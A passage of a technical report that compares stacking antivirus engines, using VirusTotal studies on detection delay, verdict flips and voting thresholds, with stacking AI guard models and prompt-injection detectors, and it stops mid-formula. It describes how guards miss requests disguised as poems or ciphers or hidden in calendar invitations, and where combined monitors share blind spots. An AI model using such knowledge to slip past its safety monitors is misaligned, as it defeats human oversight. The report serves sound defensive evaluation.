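- A new family has no code or origin in common with anything vendors have analysed.

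An engine that only compared hashes would miss new files from a known malware family, new variants of that family, and new families. A good signature for a family can catch thousands of new files, and often new variants too. Nobody has written a signature for a new family yet, so an engine can catch it only through heuristics or by watching what the malware does.

In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022), van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues analysed a year of VirusTotal reports on 235 million files, of which 209.6 million were new to the site. They could assign 62% of the new files to a known family after the first scan, using the names that engines gave them. Some of the other 38% may also belong to known families, because engines often give a file a generic name at first and identify its family later.

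Other researchers repeatedly scanned smaller collections to see how detection changed. In *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, Haq, Abhishta and colleagues used recent samples from MalwareBazaar, a site where security researchers share malware.

| Study | Files scanned repeatedly | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop and colleagues | 1,599 files from honeypots in 2008 | The files, many of them altered copies of each other |
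| Zhu and colleagues, main collection | 14,423 files on their first day on VirusTotal | The files, whether malicious or harmless |
| Zhu and colleagues, test sets | 120 disguised copies of four known ransomware programs | The disguise |
| Haq and colleagues | 1,500 samples shared in November 2023 | The files, all of which a labelling tool could place in a family |

None of these studies tested engines on new families alone. That would be hard, because researchers usually recognise a family only after somebody has analysed and named a few of its members. The results below therefore mostly concern the easier kinds of new malware.

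### How long a stack leaves a computer exposed

The time at risk is the time between a malicious file's first appearance and its detection. Under the one-out-of-n rule, a stack blocks the file as soon as its fastest engine flags it. If the engines take times T₁ to Tₙ, then

time at risk of the stack = min(T₁, …, Tₙ)

Different engines may be fastest on different files. Suppose engine A catches one file immediately but takes ten days to catch another, and engine B does the opposite. Each engine's average time at risk is five days, but a stack of both has no time at risk. If both engines were slow on the same file, each would still average five days, and so would the stack. A buyer therefore can't tell from two vendors' average speeds how much time a second engine would save.

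Bishop and colleagues scanned files for 30 days and reported, for each leading engine, the share of file-days missed and the share of files missed at least once. Dividing the first by the second gives a rough idea of how long each engine took to detect the files it had missed.

| Engine | File-days missed | Files missed at least once | Average days missed per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-7 | 13 | 1 | 13 |
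| AV-16 | 22 | 16 | just over 1 |
| AV-17 | 28 | 2 | 14 |
| AV-26 | 72 | 8 | 9 |
| AV-6 | 86 | 4 | 22 |

AV-16 and AV-17 had similar miss rates, but AV-16 missed 16 files for about a day each, while AV-17 missed two files for about two weeks each. Someone worried about malware that spreads within hours would prefer AV-17 because it missed fewer files, but someone who can clean up an infection the next day might prefer AV-16.

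The average can also hide files that an engine never catches. AV-23 had a shorter average time at risk than AV-18 but had left more files undetected by the end of the study. Bishop and colleagues suggest that vendors differ in which malware they deal with first. If one vendor gives low priority to malware that a customer urgently needs protection from, a second vendor may have given it higher priority.

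These times are measured from when a file reaches the researchers, which may be after it reaches its first victim. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared VirusTotal with records from tens of millions of computers running one company's antivirus product. Files appeared on VirusTotal a median of 4.4 hours after they appeared on those computers. That delay hardly matters for a file that engines take two weeks to detect, but an attack that lasts an hour would be over before the file reached VirusTotal.

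Attackers also try to lengthen the time at risk. Malware developers often scan their own programs on VirusTotal and keep changing them until no engine flags them. When this works, every engine misses the file on its first day, so running more of these engines gives no protection until one vendor reacts. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that 0.3% of new files, more than half a million in a year, had no flags at first and several later. This is probably an underestimate, since a file was counted only if somebody had it scanned again.

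The researchers found more undetected files by grouping all 235 million files by structure. In 29,000 of the groups, several engines had flagged most of the files. These groups also contained 190,000 files that no engine had flagged, many of which are probably new malware variants. For most of the year, the researchers collected reports only on files that at least one engine had flagged, so a full year of data on unflagged files would probably have contained many more.

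### What engines learned in a month

Haq and colleagues collected VirusTotal's results for the same 1,500 samples every day for 90 days to measure how much detection improves with time. On the first day, an average of about 64% of engines flagged a sample. The average rose to almost 69% over the first 30 days and then stayed nearly flat.

Late detection therefore explains only a small part of what the engines missed. On average, 36% of engines did not flag a sample at first. About one in seven of these (five percentage points) flagged it within a month, and the rest still had not flagged it after three months.

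This probably understates how quickly engines catch up. People had shared the samples on MalwareBazaar between 10 and 17 November 2023, but Haq and colleagues collected their first results on 21 November. Vendors had already had at least four days to react, and the fastest may have needed only a few hours. The measure also counts every result other than "malicious" as a failure to detect the malware, including results from engines that can't process that type of file and so would never detect it.

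Detection rates also varied by malware family, and even a common, well-known family could be hard for many engines to catch. In a larger set of 635,478 samples, which included about 21,000 from the sLoad family, an average of 77% of engines flagged a Dridex sample but only 39% flagged an sLoad sample. Detection of sLoad was somewhat better in older scans, but still not close to that of Dridex.

Haq and colleagues also simulated stacks by choosing engines at random and blocking a sample if any of them flagged it. The stacks improved slightly between day 1 and day 30, then barely changed by day 60. One would expect this if the fastest engine in a stack had often flagged the sample before the study began.

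They concluded that the best number of engines is between three and seven, because detection improved little beyond that. They did not take licence fees into account. They also didn't test any harmless files, so they could not count the false alarms that each extra engine would cause.

### The same ransomware in two disguises

Zhu and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of disguise alone. They started with four ransomware programs that 49 to 56 of their 65 engines already detected. They then disguised 120 copies, 60 with Code Virtualizer and 60 with Themida, tools that legitimate companies use to protect their software from copying.

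Engines detected more of the files on the last day than on the first, but the two sets remained very different:

| | Code Virtualizer files | Themida files |
|---|---|---|
| Days in the study | 105 | 97 |
| Engines that caught nearly all the files on the last day | 49 of 65 (75.4%) | 16 of 65 (24.6%) |

Both sets contain the same four programs, so the disguise most likely explains the gap. After 14 weeks of daily scans, most engines still could not reliably recognise ransomware disguised with Themida. All four programs were known before the study, so the result is only weak evidence about ransomware from a new family.

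An engine may also flag a disguised file without recognising the ransomware inside. Zhu and colleagues applied the same two tools to a sorting program and a text editor, which produced 80 harmless files. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least one of them, and about a quarter flagged more than 70%. Some well-known engines, including those of Microsoft, McAfee and Symantec, caught most of the disguised ransomware but also flagged most of the disguised harmless files, probably because they treated the disguise as suspicious.

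Choosing a stack by its time at risk favours engines that flag every disguised program, because they will often be the first to flag new malware. Under the one-out-of-n rule, such an engine will also block every legitimate program disguised in the same way.

### Verdicts that change overnight

Engines' verdicts switch back and forth between benign and malicious. If engines only learned to detect new malware, each one would change its verdict on a malicious file just once, from benign to malicious. Zhu and colleagues counted 2,571,809 label flips, which are changes in one engine's verdict on an unchanged file between two scans. Flips made up less than 1% of their 342 million verdicts, but because 65 engines scanned every file, the average file had about one flip every two days.

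More than two-thirds of the flips were part of "hazards", in which an engine changes its verdict and changes it back the next day. Some verdicts alternated like this for several days, the longest for 19 days. Three engines, AegisLab, F-Secure and VIPRE, produced more than a third of all flips.

VirusTotal reports each engine's version and the date of its last update, which allowed Zhu and colleagues to look for causes.

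| Likely cause | Share of flips |
|---|---|
| The vendor updated the engine between the two scans | 67% |
| VirusTotal's machines were running different versions of the engine | 3% |
| Unknown: same version and update date, different verdict | 15% |
| Unknown: version or date missing | 15% |

VirusTotal runs copies of the same engine on many machines and doesn't always update them all at once. On day 175 of the study, CrowdStrike's engine changed its verdict on 3,739 files, then changed back a day later. For most of these files, VirusTotal had used a newer version of the engine on day 175 than on the days before and after.

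Waiting for all the engines to settle doesn't work either. Only 9.37% of files had no verdict changes from day 50 to the end of the study, which is exactly the share of files that no engine ever flagged. So for every file that any engine ever flagged, at least one engine changed its verdict after day 50. Leaving out the 15 least stable engines makes a big difference. For 43% of files, none of the other 50 engines changed its verdict during the study.

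VirusTotal can also change the number of engines that flag a file by adding or removing engines. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compares two sets of reports on ten malicious Android apps, from July and November 2019. Two of the apps lost correct flags because VirusTotal had removed the engines that gave them. Another app's total stayed the same because Zillya's engine had started flagging it and Trustlook's had stopped. A file's total can therefore change when no vendor has learned anything new about the file, and it can stay the same when individual engines' verdicts change.

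### Detections that engines lose

A regression occurs when an engine stops flagging a malicious file that it used to catch. Gashi and colleagues counted regressions on 2,185 malicious files over 135 days, and 40 of the 46 engines had at least one.

| Engine | Files it stopped flagging at least once | Total regressions |
|---|---|---|
| MicroWorld-eScan | 2,023 | 21,494 |
| Quick Heal | 1,643 | 1,663 |
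| Fortinet | 1,050 | 1,051 |
| Trend Micro | 589 | 703 |
| Symantec | 99 | 108 |
| Kaspersky | 11 | 11 |
| Comodo | 0 | 0 |
| AVG | 0 | 0 |

MicroWorld-eScan caused about three-quarters of the regressions, and on average it stopped detecting each affected file more than ten times. BitDefender's engine, which eScan reportedly licenses, had only two regressions. If eScan was already using that engine, the fault probably lay in how eScan's version ran on VirusTotal, not in BitDefender's signatures. Quick Heal and Fortinet, by contrast, stopped detecting nearly every affected file exactly once. A single bad update could cause this if one signature covered most of the collection.

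Vendors may remove a signature because it causes false alarms, or replace many specific signatures with a few general ones to make the engine run faster. Gashi and colleagues suspected that some vendors did this without checking whether the new signatures still caught the old malware. They looked at whether engines lost detections on the same days that they changed the names they gave to malware, since a name change suggests that the vendor has just rewritten its signatures. Name changes and lost detections coincided closely for three engines. But six others changed names without losing any detections, so rewriting signatures evidently doesn't have to cause losses.

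Regressions complicate the formula for time at risk, which assumes that an engine keeps flagging a file once it has caught it. In one example, engine B catches a file on day 2 but stops flagging it on day 4, before engine A catches it on day 5.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A | miss | miss | miss | miss | flag |
| Engine B | miss | flag | flag | miss | miss |
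| Stack | miss | flag | flag | miss | flag |

The formula gives the stack a time at risk of one day, but the stack lets the file through on two. This is still better than either engine alone, since A misses the file on four of the five days and B on three. A second engine can therefore protect a buyer from the first vendor's bad updates as well as its slow detection, unless both vendors stop detecting the same file at the same time. A system that keeps past detections would avoid the gap on day 4, but it would also keep old false alarms.

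### Late, differently defined or differently named

Engines may disagree about a file because some begin detecting it sooner than others. In that case, more of them will flag it over the following weeks. But two other kinds of disagreement can last indefinitely, because neither engine is necessarily wrong.

Vendors may define "malicious" differently. If a free video player fills the screen with advertisements but doesn't steal anything, one vendor may flag it as potentially unwanted software while another leaves it alone. Engines also disagree about damaged files. Honeypots sometimes capture only part of a malicious program, which then can't run. Bishop and colleagues excluded such files because engines followed "contradicting policies" on whether to flag them. If they had counted these files as malware, a second engine would have appeared to catch many threats that the first one missed,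 even though the files were harmless.

Engines can also flag the same file as malicious but give it different names. Gashi and colleagues list the results of 40 engines that all flagged one copy of a worm best known as Conficker.

| Name of the family | Engines |
|---|---|
| Conficker | 13 |
| Kido | 12 |
| Downadup or Downad | 8 |
| Something else, such as "Generic", "Banker" or just a number | 7 |

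Conficker, Kido and Downadup are names for the same worm. A program that counted each name separately would find that at most 13 of the 40 engines agreed, when 33 did.

Researchers use tools such as AVClass to correct for this. AVClass takes a name like "Net-Worm.Win32.Kido.ih" and discards the parts for the type of malware, the operating system and the variant. It then replaces known aliases, so that Kido and Downadup could both become Conficker, and picks the family with the most support among the engines. It can also report whether the names suggest malware or merely unwanted software. But people have to keep its lists up to date. To process their year of reports, van Liebergen and colleagues had to expand the list of known terms from 1,354 to 2,828 and the rules for aliases and similar cases from 1,579 to 2,496.

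Names vary just as much for mobile malware. *An Analysis of Android Malware* reports that, across 2.47 million malicious Android samples, no two engines had more than 29% of their family names in common. The engines also disagreed about which samples to flag, and no pair jointly flagged more than 52% of them. Names also change over time. Symantec's engine renamed one file from "Trojan.ADH.2" to the vaguer "Packed.Generic.382". *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* finds that the families assigned by automatic tools change as VirusTotal's results do.

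Disagreement over names matters to the people who clean up after an infection, because ransomware and an advertising program require different responses. It also matters to anyone who uses disagreement to measure how different two engines are, because two engines could give different names to every file they flag and still miss exactly the same malware. It doesn't affect a mail gateway that blocks whatever its engines flag.

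### When a few flags are worth acting on

If three of 60 engines flag an attachment that nobody has seen before, they may be the first to detect new malware, or all three may be wrong.

If the recipient can wait, the easiest check is to scan the file again. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning on three consecutive days, which is enough to identify most verdicts that change and immediately change back. If 20 engines flag the file by the third day, the first three were probably right. They could still be wrong, because vendors copy one another. More engines also flagged the harmless file from Panda over time, after Kaspersky's engine mistook it for Bredolab.

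Detection names can help too, since three engines that name the same malware family provide better evidence than three that report only something "generic" or "suspicious". If all three call the file unwanted software, the organisation can decide whether to allow such software, which more scans won't settle. If the file's code was obfuscated with a tool such as Themida, the three engines may have detected only the obfuscation.

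A single flag that appears later is usually a false alarm. In Zhu and colleagues' main collection, about 81% of the files that had no flags on the first day received at least one during the following year. More than nine in ten of these files never had two flags on the same day. Most of them were probably harmless, though nobody checked them individually.

Still, many engines occasionally flag a file that previously had a clean report. *Maat* (2020) describes a supposedly harmless Android app that no engine had flagged in an earlier report. When the researchers resubmitted it in 2018, 17 engines flagged it. They may have found a real threat or repeated one vendor's mistake, and we can't tell which from the number of flags alone.

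### New harms and different policies in guard models

The three kinds of novelty have rough equivalents for guard models. A reworded request for instructions to make a poison is like a new file. The same request hidden in a poem or a cipher is like a disguised variant. A type of attack invented after the guard was trained is like a new family. Rewording alone should evade a guard less often than a changed byte evades an engine that compares hashes, since guards learn from many phrasings of the same request. But if attackers begin to hide instructions for AI agents in calendar invitations, a guard trained only on ordinary conversations may miss nearly all of these attacks, and so may a second guard with similar training data.

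The time at risk could then be much longer than for antivirus. VirusTotal recorded 300 releases of Comodo's engine during the 135 days of Gashi and colleagues' study, while Meta took 16 months to go from the first generation of Llama Guard to the fourth. An operator that runs a published model on its own machines keeps the same blind spots until the developer trains a new version and the operator installs it. A vendor can update a hosted service sooner, and an operator that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can add a rule to the written policy the same day, although the model still has to apply the rule correctly. If two guards receive updates at different times, an operator that uses both benefits from whichever improves first.

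A guard model that runs with the same weights and settings, and without random sampling, should give a prompt the same verdict next month as it does today. It won't lose detections overnight as antivirus engines can, but it could lose them when the operator installs a new version, so the operator should rerun old attacks before switching.

Differences in policy are likely to cause more trouble for guards than for antivirus, because people disagree more about acceptable speech than about ransomware. Suppose guard A allows questions about high doses of prescription drugs and guard B blocks them. In a test based on B's policy, A appears to miss these prompts and B appears to catch them. For a hospital, though, B's verdicts are false alarms. Under the one-out-of-n rule, a stack would apply the strictest guard's policy on each subject, whether or not the operator wanted it.

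A buyer should therefore decide which test prompts count as harmful for its own service before comparing the guards' verdicts. Treating Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as "block" instead of "allow" could also turn many apparent disagreements with another guard into agreements, without changing either model.

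## Turning several verdicts into one decision

An operator that runs several detectors needs a rule for when they disagree. Requiring more detectors to flag an item reduces false alarms but adds misses. The operator can also count only the detectors it trusts, or give some verdicts more weight. Antivirus researchers have tried all of these approaches, often to label files for their own experiments.

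### When one flag is enough

Of the 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 93 explain how the researchers turned VirusTotal's verdicts into labels. In 82 of those, the researchers required a minimum number or share of engines to flag a file. The most common minimum by far was one engine (the one-out-of-n rule), used in 50 papers.

It was also unstable. Zhu and colleagues applied different thresholds to the daily verdicts on their 14,423 files and counted the files whose label changed at least once during the year.

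| Flags required, out of 65 engines | Files whose label changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

When one flag is enough to label a file malicious, a brief mistake by any of the 65 engines changes the label. Many of these mistakes lasted a single day, and ignoring one-day changes reduces the 41.6% to 14.3%. Requiring a second flag works much better, because two engines rarely make a brief mistake about the same file on the same day.

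High thresholds are unstable for a different reason. Many files have totals near them, so one or two engines can change the result. Of the 6,733 files that had at least 40 flags on some day of the year, 4,357 had fewer than 40 on another. At thresholds from 2 to 31 flags, fewer than 10% of files ever changed label.

### Thresholds on files of known type

A stable label can still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues also tested thresholds on files they knew to be malicious or harmless. They measured recall, the share of malicious files that a threshold catches, and precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious.

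In a test on 120 disguised ransomware files and 156 ordinary harmless programs, any threshold from 2 to about 15 engines flagging a file worked well. The engines raised almost no false alarms on the harmless programs, so there was little reason to require more flags.

They then replaced the ordinary programs with their 80 obfuscated harmless ones. To reach 95% precision, they now had to require between 45 and 55 flags, which caught only about half the malware. Precision was even this high partly because most of the test files were malicious. Catching 60 of the 120 malicious files at 95% precision means wrongly flagging about three of the 80 harmless ones, or 4%. If only one obfuscated file in 100 were malicious, the same rule would have a precision of about 12%.

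This probably happened because many engines treated obfuscation itself as a sign of malware. A threshold removes false alarms that only a few engines raise, but here many engines raised the same one. To let a harmless obfuscated program through, the threshold has to be higher than the number of engines that flag obfuscation, and many of the disguised ransomware files don't have enough flags to reach a threshold that high.

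Choosing engines that can detect disguised malware could help more than changing the threshold. Zhu and colleagues found that Kaspersky, Jiangmin and Zillya caught most of the disguised ransomware with relatively few false alarms. However, anyone who picked those three would be basing the choice on the 200 files in that test, so they would need to check it on new ones.

### A chosen set of trusted engines

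In ten of the surveyed papers, researchers counted only engines they considered reputable, without giving a clear criterion for choosing them. Their choices differed. One group trusted five engines, only two of which were on another group's list. Zhu and colleagues found three published lists for Windows programs, naming nine engines in total. Only Kaspersky and Symantec appeared on more than one list.

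Under the one-out-of-n rule, where a flag from any engine is enough, using fewer engines can only reduce false alarms and add misses. It also made labels much more stable. Only 1.8% of files changed label with the nine engines, compared with 41.6% with all 65.

Reputation was a poor guide to accuracy on obfuscated files, though. AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec, all among the nine, each flagged most of the harmless obfuscated programs. When the test included those programs, the nine engines could not reach 90% precision without missing about half the malware, so they did little better than the full set. When the harmless programs were ordinary ones, the nine worked best with a threshold of one or two engines, and requiring all nine to agree again missed half the malware.

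### Majority voting

Majority voting is a threshold rule whose threshold rises with the number of detectors, such as two out of three or three out of five. Bishop and colleagues tested it on every stack with an odd number of engines drawn from their 26, using 1,599 malicious files from 2008. The table shows the share of stacks that detected every file.

| Engines in the stack | One flag is enough | A majority must flag |
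|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 87% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 97% | 5.2% |
| 13 | over 99.99% | 5.4% |
| 25 | 100% | 0% |

Adding engines hardly helped, because each larger stack also needed more flags to reach a majority. The last row is zero because 14 of the 26 engines missed the same file on one day. Only 12 flagged it, and a majority of 25 is 13, so no stack of 25 could have caught it.

Few majority stacks were perfect, but most were good. On average, two-out-of-three voting missed about a fifth as much as a single engine, and a pair under the one-out-of-n rule missed about a tenth as much. Ten of the 26 engines missed at least 1% of file-days on their own, but no majority stack of nine or more engines did.

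Bishop and colleagues got better results by keeping the threshold at two or three flags while adding engines. With a threshold of two, 90% of stacks missed nothing once they had about eight engines, compared with five or six for a threshold of one. A threshold of three took more than ten. An operator with enough engines can therefore require a second flag before blocking a file without many extra misses. But all the files in this study were malicious, so the researchers couldn't measure how many false alarms the extra flags would have prevented.

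### Learned weights

Every rule so far gives each counted engine one vote. In *Better Malware Ground Truth*, Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2015) estimated how much each vendor's vote should count, using verdicts on 279,327 files that first appeared on VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014.

Suppose engine i flags a share dᵢ of malicious files and fᵢ of harmless ones. If engines err independently, their verdicts multiply the odds that a file is malicious by

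∏ dᵢ/fᵢ (engines that flag the file) × ∏ (1 − dᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ) (engines that don't)

Suppose engine A flags 90% of malicious files and 1% of harmless ones, while engine B flags 60% and 20%. If only A flags a file, the odds that it is malicious are multiplied by 90 × 0.5 = 45. If only B flags it, they are multiplied by 3 × 0.10 = 0.3. Both files have one flag out of two, so any threshold rule based on the number of flags would treat them the same.

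These rates are unknown when nobody knows which files are malicious. Kantchelian and colleagues estimated them by expectation maximisation. This method starts with a guess at the true labels, works out each engine's error rates from that guess, uses the rates to improve the labels, and repeats. The resulting labels were consistently more accurate than those from any threshold rule.

They also tried a simpler method for people who have some correctly labelled files. Logistic regression uses those files to fit a weight for each engine, then adds up the weights of the engines that flag a new file. Trained on only 100 labelled files, it caught 80% of malware with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files. The best threshold rule caught 60% at the same false alarm rate, so it missed twice as much malware.

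Zhu and colleagues criticise this work for assuming that engines are independent. If five brands all use engine A, the formula multiplies the odds by 90 five times, for a total factor of nearly six billion, when the evidence justifies only a factor of 90. Logistic regression is less prone to this error because it fits all the weights together and can divide one engine's weight among its copies. Zhu and colleagues also point out that Kantchelian and colleagues had no independently confirmed malware and assumed that VirusTotal's verdicts were settled after four weeks. A mistake that most engines never corrected would therefore have been treated as correct.

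Weights can also reflect how serious each kind of error is. *Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth* (Algaith, 2019) studied "optimal adjudication", which chooses the decisions that minimise the total loss from misses and false alarms. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the loss is lowest when the system blocks every combination of verdicts for which more than one input in 51 is harmful. Algaith found that optimal adjudication reduced the total loss significantly compared with one-out-of-n, unanimous or majority voting.

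An operator can estimate those shares by counting labelled examples for each combination, without assuming that the detectors' verdicts are independent. But five detectors can produce 32 combinations of verdicts and ten can produce 1,024, many of which will occur too rarely to give a good estimate.

### Five guards and a million prompts

The arithmetic is harsher for guard models because almost all of their traffic is harmless. Suppose an operator runs five guards, each of which misses 10% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If their false alarms are independent, a harmless prompt gets past all five with probability 0.98⁵ = 0.904, so the one-out-of-five rule blocks 9.6% of harmless prompts. A two-out-of-five rule also lets through any prompt that exactly one guard flags:

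1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 0.0038, or about 0.4%

Now suppose a million prompts arrive, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Rule | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | 100 | 19,980 |
| At least one of five flags | fewer than 1 | 95,983 |
| At least two of five flag | fewer than 1 | 3,839 |
| At least three of five flag | 9 | 78 |

If the guards' errors were independent, the two-out-of-five rule would miss almost nothing and block about a fifth as many harmless prompts as one guard alone. Even so, roughly four in five of the prompts it blocked would be harmless.

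Real guards are likely to make mistakes on the same prompts. In the earlier mix of 900 plain and 100 disguised harmful prompts, each guard misses 2% of the plain ones and 82% of the disguised ones. Suppose also that 2% of harmless prompts concern a sensitive subject such as hacking or drug doses, and that each guard flags 51% of these and 1% of the rest. Overall, each guard still misses 10% of harmful prompts and flags 2% of harmless ones.

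| Rule | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | 100 | 19,980 |
| At least one of five flags | 37 | 67,397 |
| At least two of five flag | 78 | 17,438 |
| At least three of five flag | 96 | 10,374 |

Correlated misses hurt under every rule. Correlated false alarms help the one-out-of-five rule, because the guards flag many of the same harmless prompts instead of each adding different ones. But they make the two-out-of-five rule much worse. It now blocks more than four times as many harmless prompts as before and still misses 78 harmful ones. With majority voting, the operator pays for five guards and catches only four more harmful prompts than with one, though the false alarms are halved.

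There is some evidence that different guards wrongly flag harmless prompts about the same subject, security. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that two detectors trained to recognise prompt injections flagged 38% and 47% of harmless prompts on security-related topics. A simple rule-based detector also flagged too many of them. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, which were not trained on the benchmark's injections, flagged only 15% and 18%, but they also caught fewer than half of the attacks. These results suggest that a guard can mistake a prompt's subject for an attack, much as antivirus engines mistook obfuscation for malware. However, the rates were measured separately for each detector, so they don't show how often two detectors flagged the same prompt.

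### Votes on different questions

Counting votes makes sense only if the guards check for the same kind of content. Suppose guard A's policy covers drugs, guard B's covers sexual content and guard C's covers hate speech. A user asks how many of a certain pill would kill someone, and only A flags the prompt. A two-out-of-three rule lets it through, even though the "allow" verdicts from B and C mean only that they found no sexual content or hate speech. The operator should block when any guard flags something in its own area, and count votes only among guards that cover the same area.

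Putting the outputs in the same form is the easy part. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared six general-purpose language models with four dedicated guards, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, by converting each guard's output to "flag" or "do not flag". This makes it possible to count votes, but it does not give the guards a common policy.

The differences can be extreme. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark based on the written policies of particular industries (and unrelated to the multilingual guard PolyGuard), includes a set of legal-sector items. Llama Guard 2 flagged all of them, while Azure Content Safety and both versions of ShieldGemma flagged none. Differences in skill alone are unlikely to produce such a split, so the guards were probably using different criteria for what to flag.

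The industry consortium MLCommons built an automatic judge for its safety benchmark, described in *AILuminate* (2025). It drew on both guard models and general-purpose language models, and every candidate had to decide whether a response violated the benchmark's own policy. Operators can likewise give their own policy to any guard that accepts a written one. If a guard's categories are fixed, they can only switch off the ones they don't want.

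Models that share a policy can still make the same mistake. In one example from *Safety-Flag*, a person writes that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged this harmless sentence and Gemma-2-9B did not, so a majority vote of the three would have blocked it.

Some detectors also give answers that are neither "block" nor "allow". *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested four language models and a set of pattern-matching rules as judges of actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. The judges could answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" passes the decision to a person. One model answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked.

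For each of the four possible stacks of three models, Yang counted how many missed actions an extra detector would catch, then added up the four counts. The rules caught 86 and a fourth model caught 22 if "review" counts as a miss, compared with 31 and 21 if it counts as a catch. Changing how "review" is counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right choice for an operator depends on whether anybody will read the referred cases before the agent acts.

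### Combined guards in recent tests

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of detectors on prompt injections aimed at web agents, AI systems that use websites for people. It ran five text detectors on 991 malicious texts and 2,707 harmless ones.

| Detector or rule | Attacks caught (of 991) | Harmless texts flagged (of 2,707) |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, the best single detector | 274 | 3 |
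| At least one of five flags | 305 | 46 |
| At least three of five flag | 58 | 0 |

Four detectors added to PromptArmor caught 31 more attacks but also raised 43 more false alarms. The combined false alarm rate, 1.70%, was almost exactly the sum of the five separate rates, so the detectors rarely flagged the same harmless text. Independent false alarms would also rarely overlap at rates this low.

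Majority voting did badly mainly because two of the five detectors caught no attacks, so the majority caught an attack only when the other three all flagged it. Of the 58 attacks that the majority caught, 56 were of a single type. An operator should therefore remove detectors that don't work on its traffic before counting votes, since they make a majority vote less accurate.

Liu and colleagues describe the increase in false alarms as slight, but it matters more on a real website. For comments and issue reports, the one-out-of-five rule wrongly flagged 2.48% of texts. The pages they came from contained an average of 6.7 such texts, so if false alarms are independent and one flag stops the agent, the rule would stop it on about 15.5% of harmless pages. Detectors that examine images showed a similar trade-off. The best single detector caught 38% of attacks with a 0.2% false alarm rate, while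 blocking when any detector raised a flag caught 50% with a 13.8% rate.

Whether a second detector is worth its false alarms depends on what the first one catches. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a test in which researchers added fixed rules and a check on agents' behaviour to a language model, and blocked anything any of the three flagged.

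| Language model | Attacks caught, alone | Attacks caught, combined | False alarms, alone | False alarms, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | no change | no change | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 | 43.4% | 55.2% | 2.2% | 11.6% |

The additions caught nothing that Gemma 4 had missed, so Gemma 4's operator would get only extra false alarms. Qwen3 flagged less readily and missed many easy attacks that matched the rules. Its operator would get 59 more detections and 47 more false alarms in this test, but real traffic contains far more harmless messages than attacks, so the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra detections many times over.

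Running more guards also costs more money and can take longer. With five guards, a million prompts require five million checks. If the guards run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest, and if they run one after another, the delays add up. Liu and colleagues did not measure delay or computing cost. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) describes a system of many small classifiers, each trained on one dataset, and warns that running all of them becomes redundant and expensive as their number grows. The system picks a few at random for each prompt. This limits the cost, but a malicious prompt that only one classifier would recognise may not reach that classifier.

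A cascade saves money by running expensive detectors only on some inputs. In the example of the million prompts, one guard flags 900 harmful prompts and 19,980 harmless ones. Sending only these to a second guard would cut the number of prompts it checks by 98%, and it could clear many of the false alarms. The second guard could catch some of the 100 harmful prompts that the first guard missed only if it also checked some of the prompts that the first guard allowed, such as those allowed with the lowest confidence.

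*Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own product, reports on a cascade that combines several classifiers with a slower second stage. On 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks, the cascade achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 97.4%, with false alarms on 1.0% of harmless inputs. Allowing 4.2% false alarms raised the score to 98.7%. The developer used one threshold for all the benchmarks, which is fairer than adjusting it for each. But the developer's claim that the system inherits none of its components' blind spots can't hold for attacks that all the components miss. The components were also designed to work together under one decision rule, an advantage that separately bought guards don't have.

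## How far AI guard models fail on the same inputs

Antivirus researchers could test dozens of engines on thousands of files and measure how often the engines missed the same files. The closest equivalent for guard models is a September 2026 study that tested four guards from four organisations on the same requests. Most other evidence is about language models in general or other kinds of safeguards.

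### Shared mistakes on exam questions

Most guard models are language models, so it matters whether language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

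| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points on Helm, where accuracy mattered more, and seven on Hugging Face. The paper's figures imply that on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while two that were each one standard deviation more accurate did so about 74% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

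They also asked 20 models to rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and compared a sample of these ratings with ones they made themselves. This task is closer to a guard model's work because it requires judgment rather than factual knowledge. The errors of models from different companies were still correlated at about 0.65.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. For a yes-or-no task, their measure reduces to

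similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

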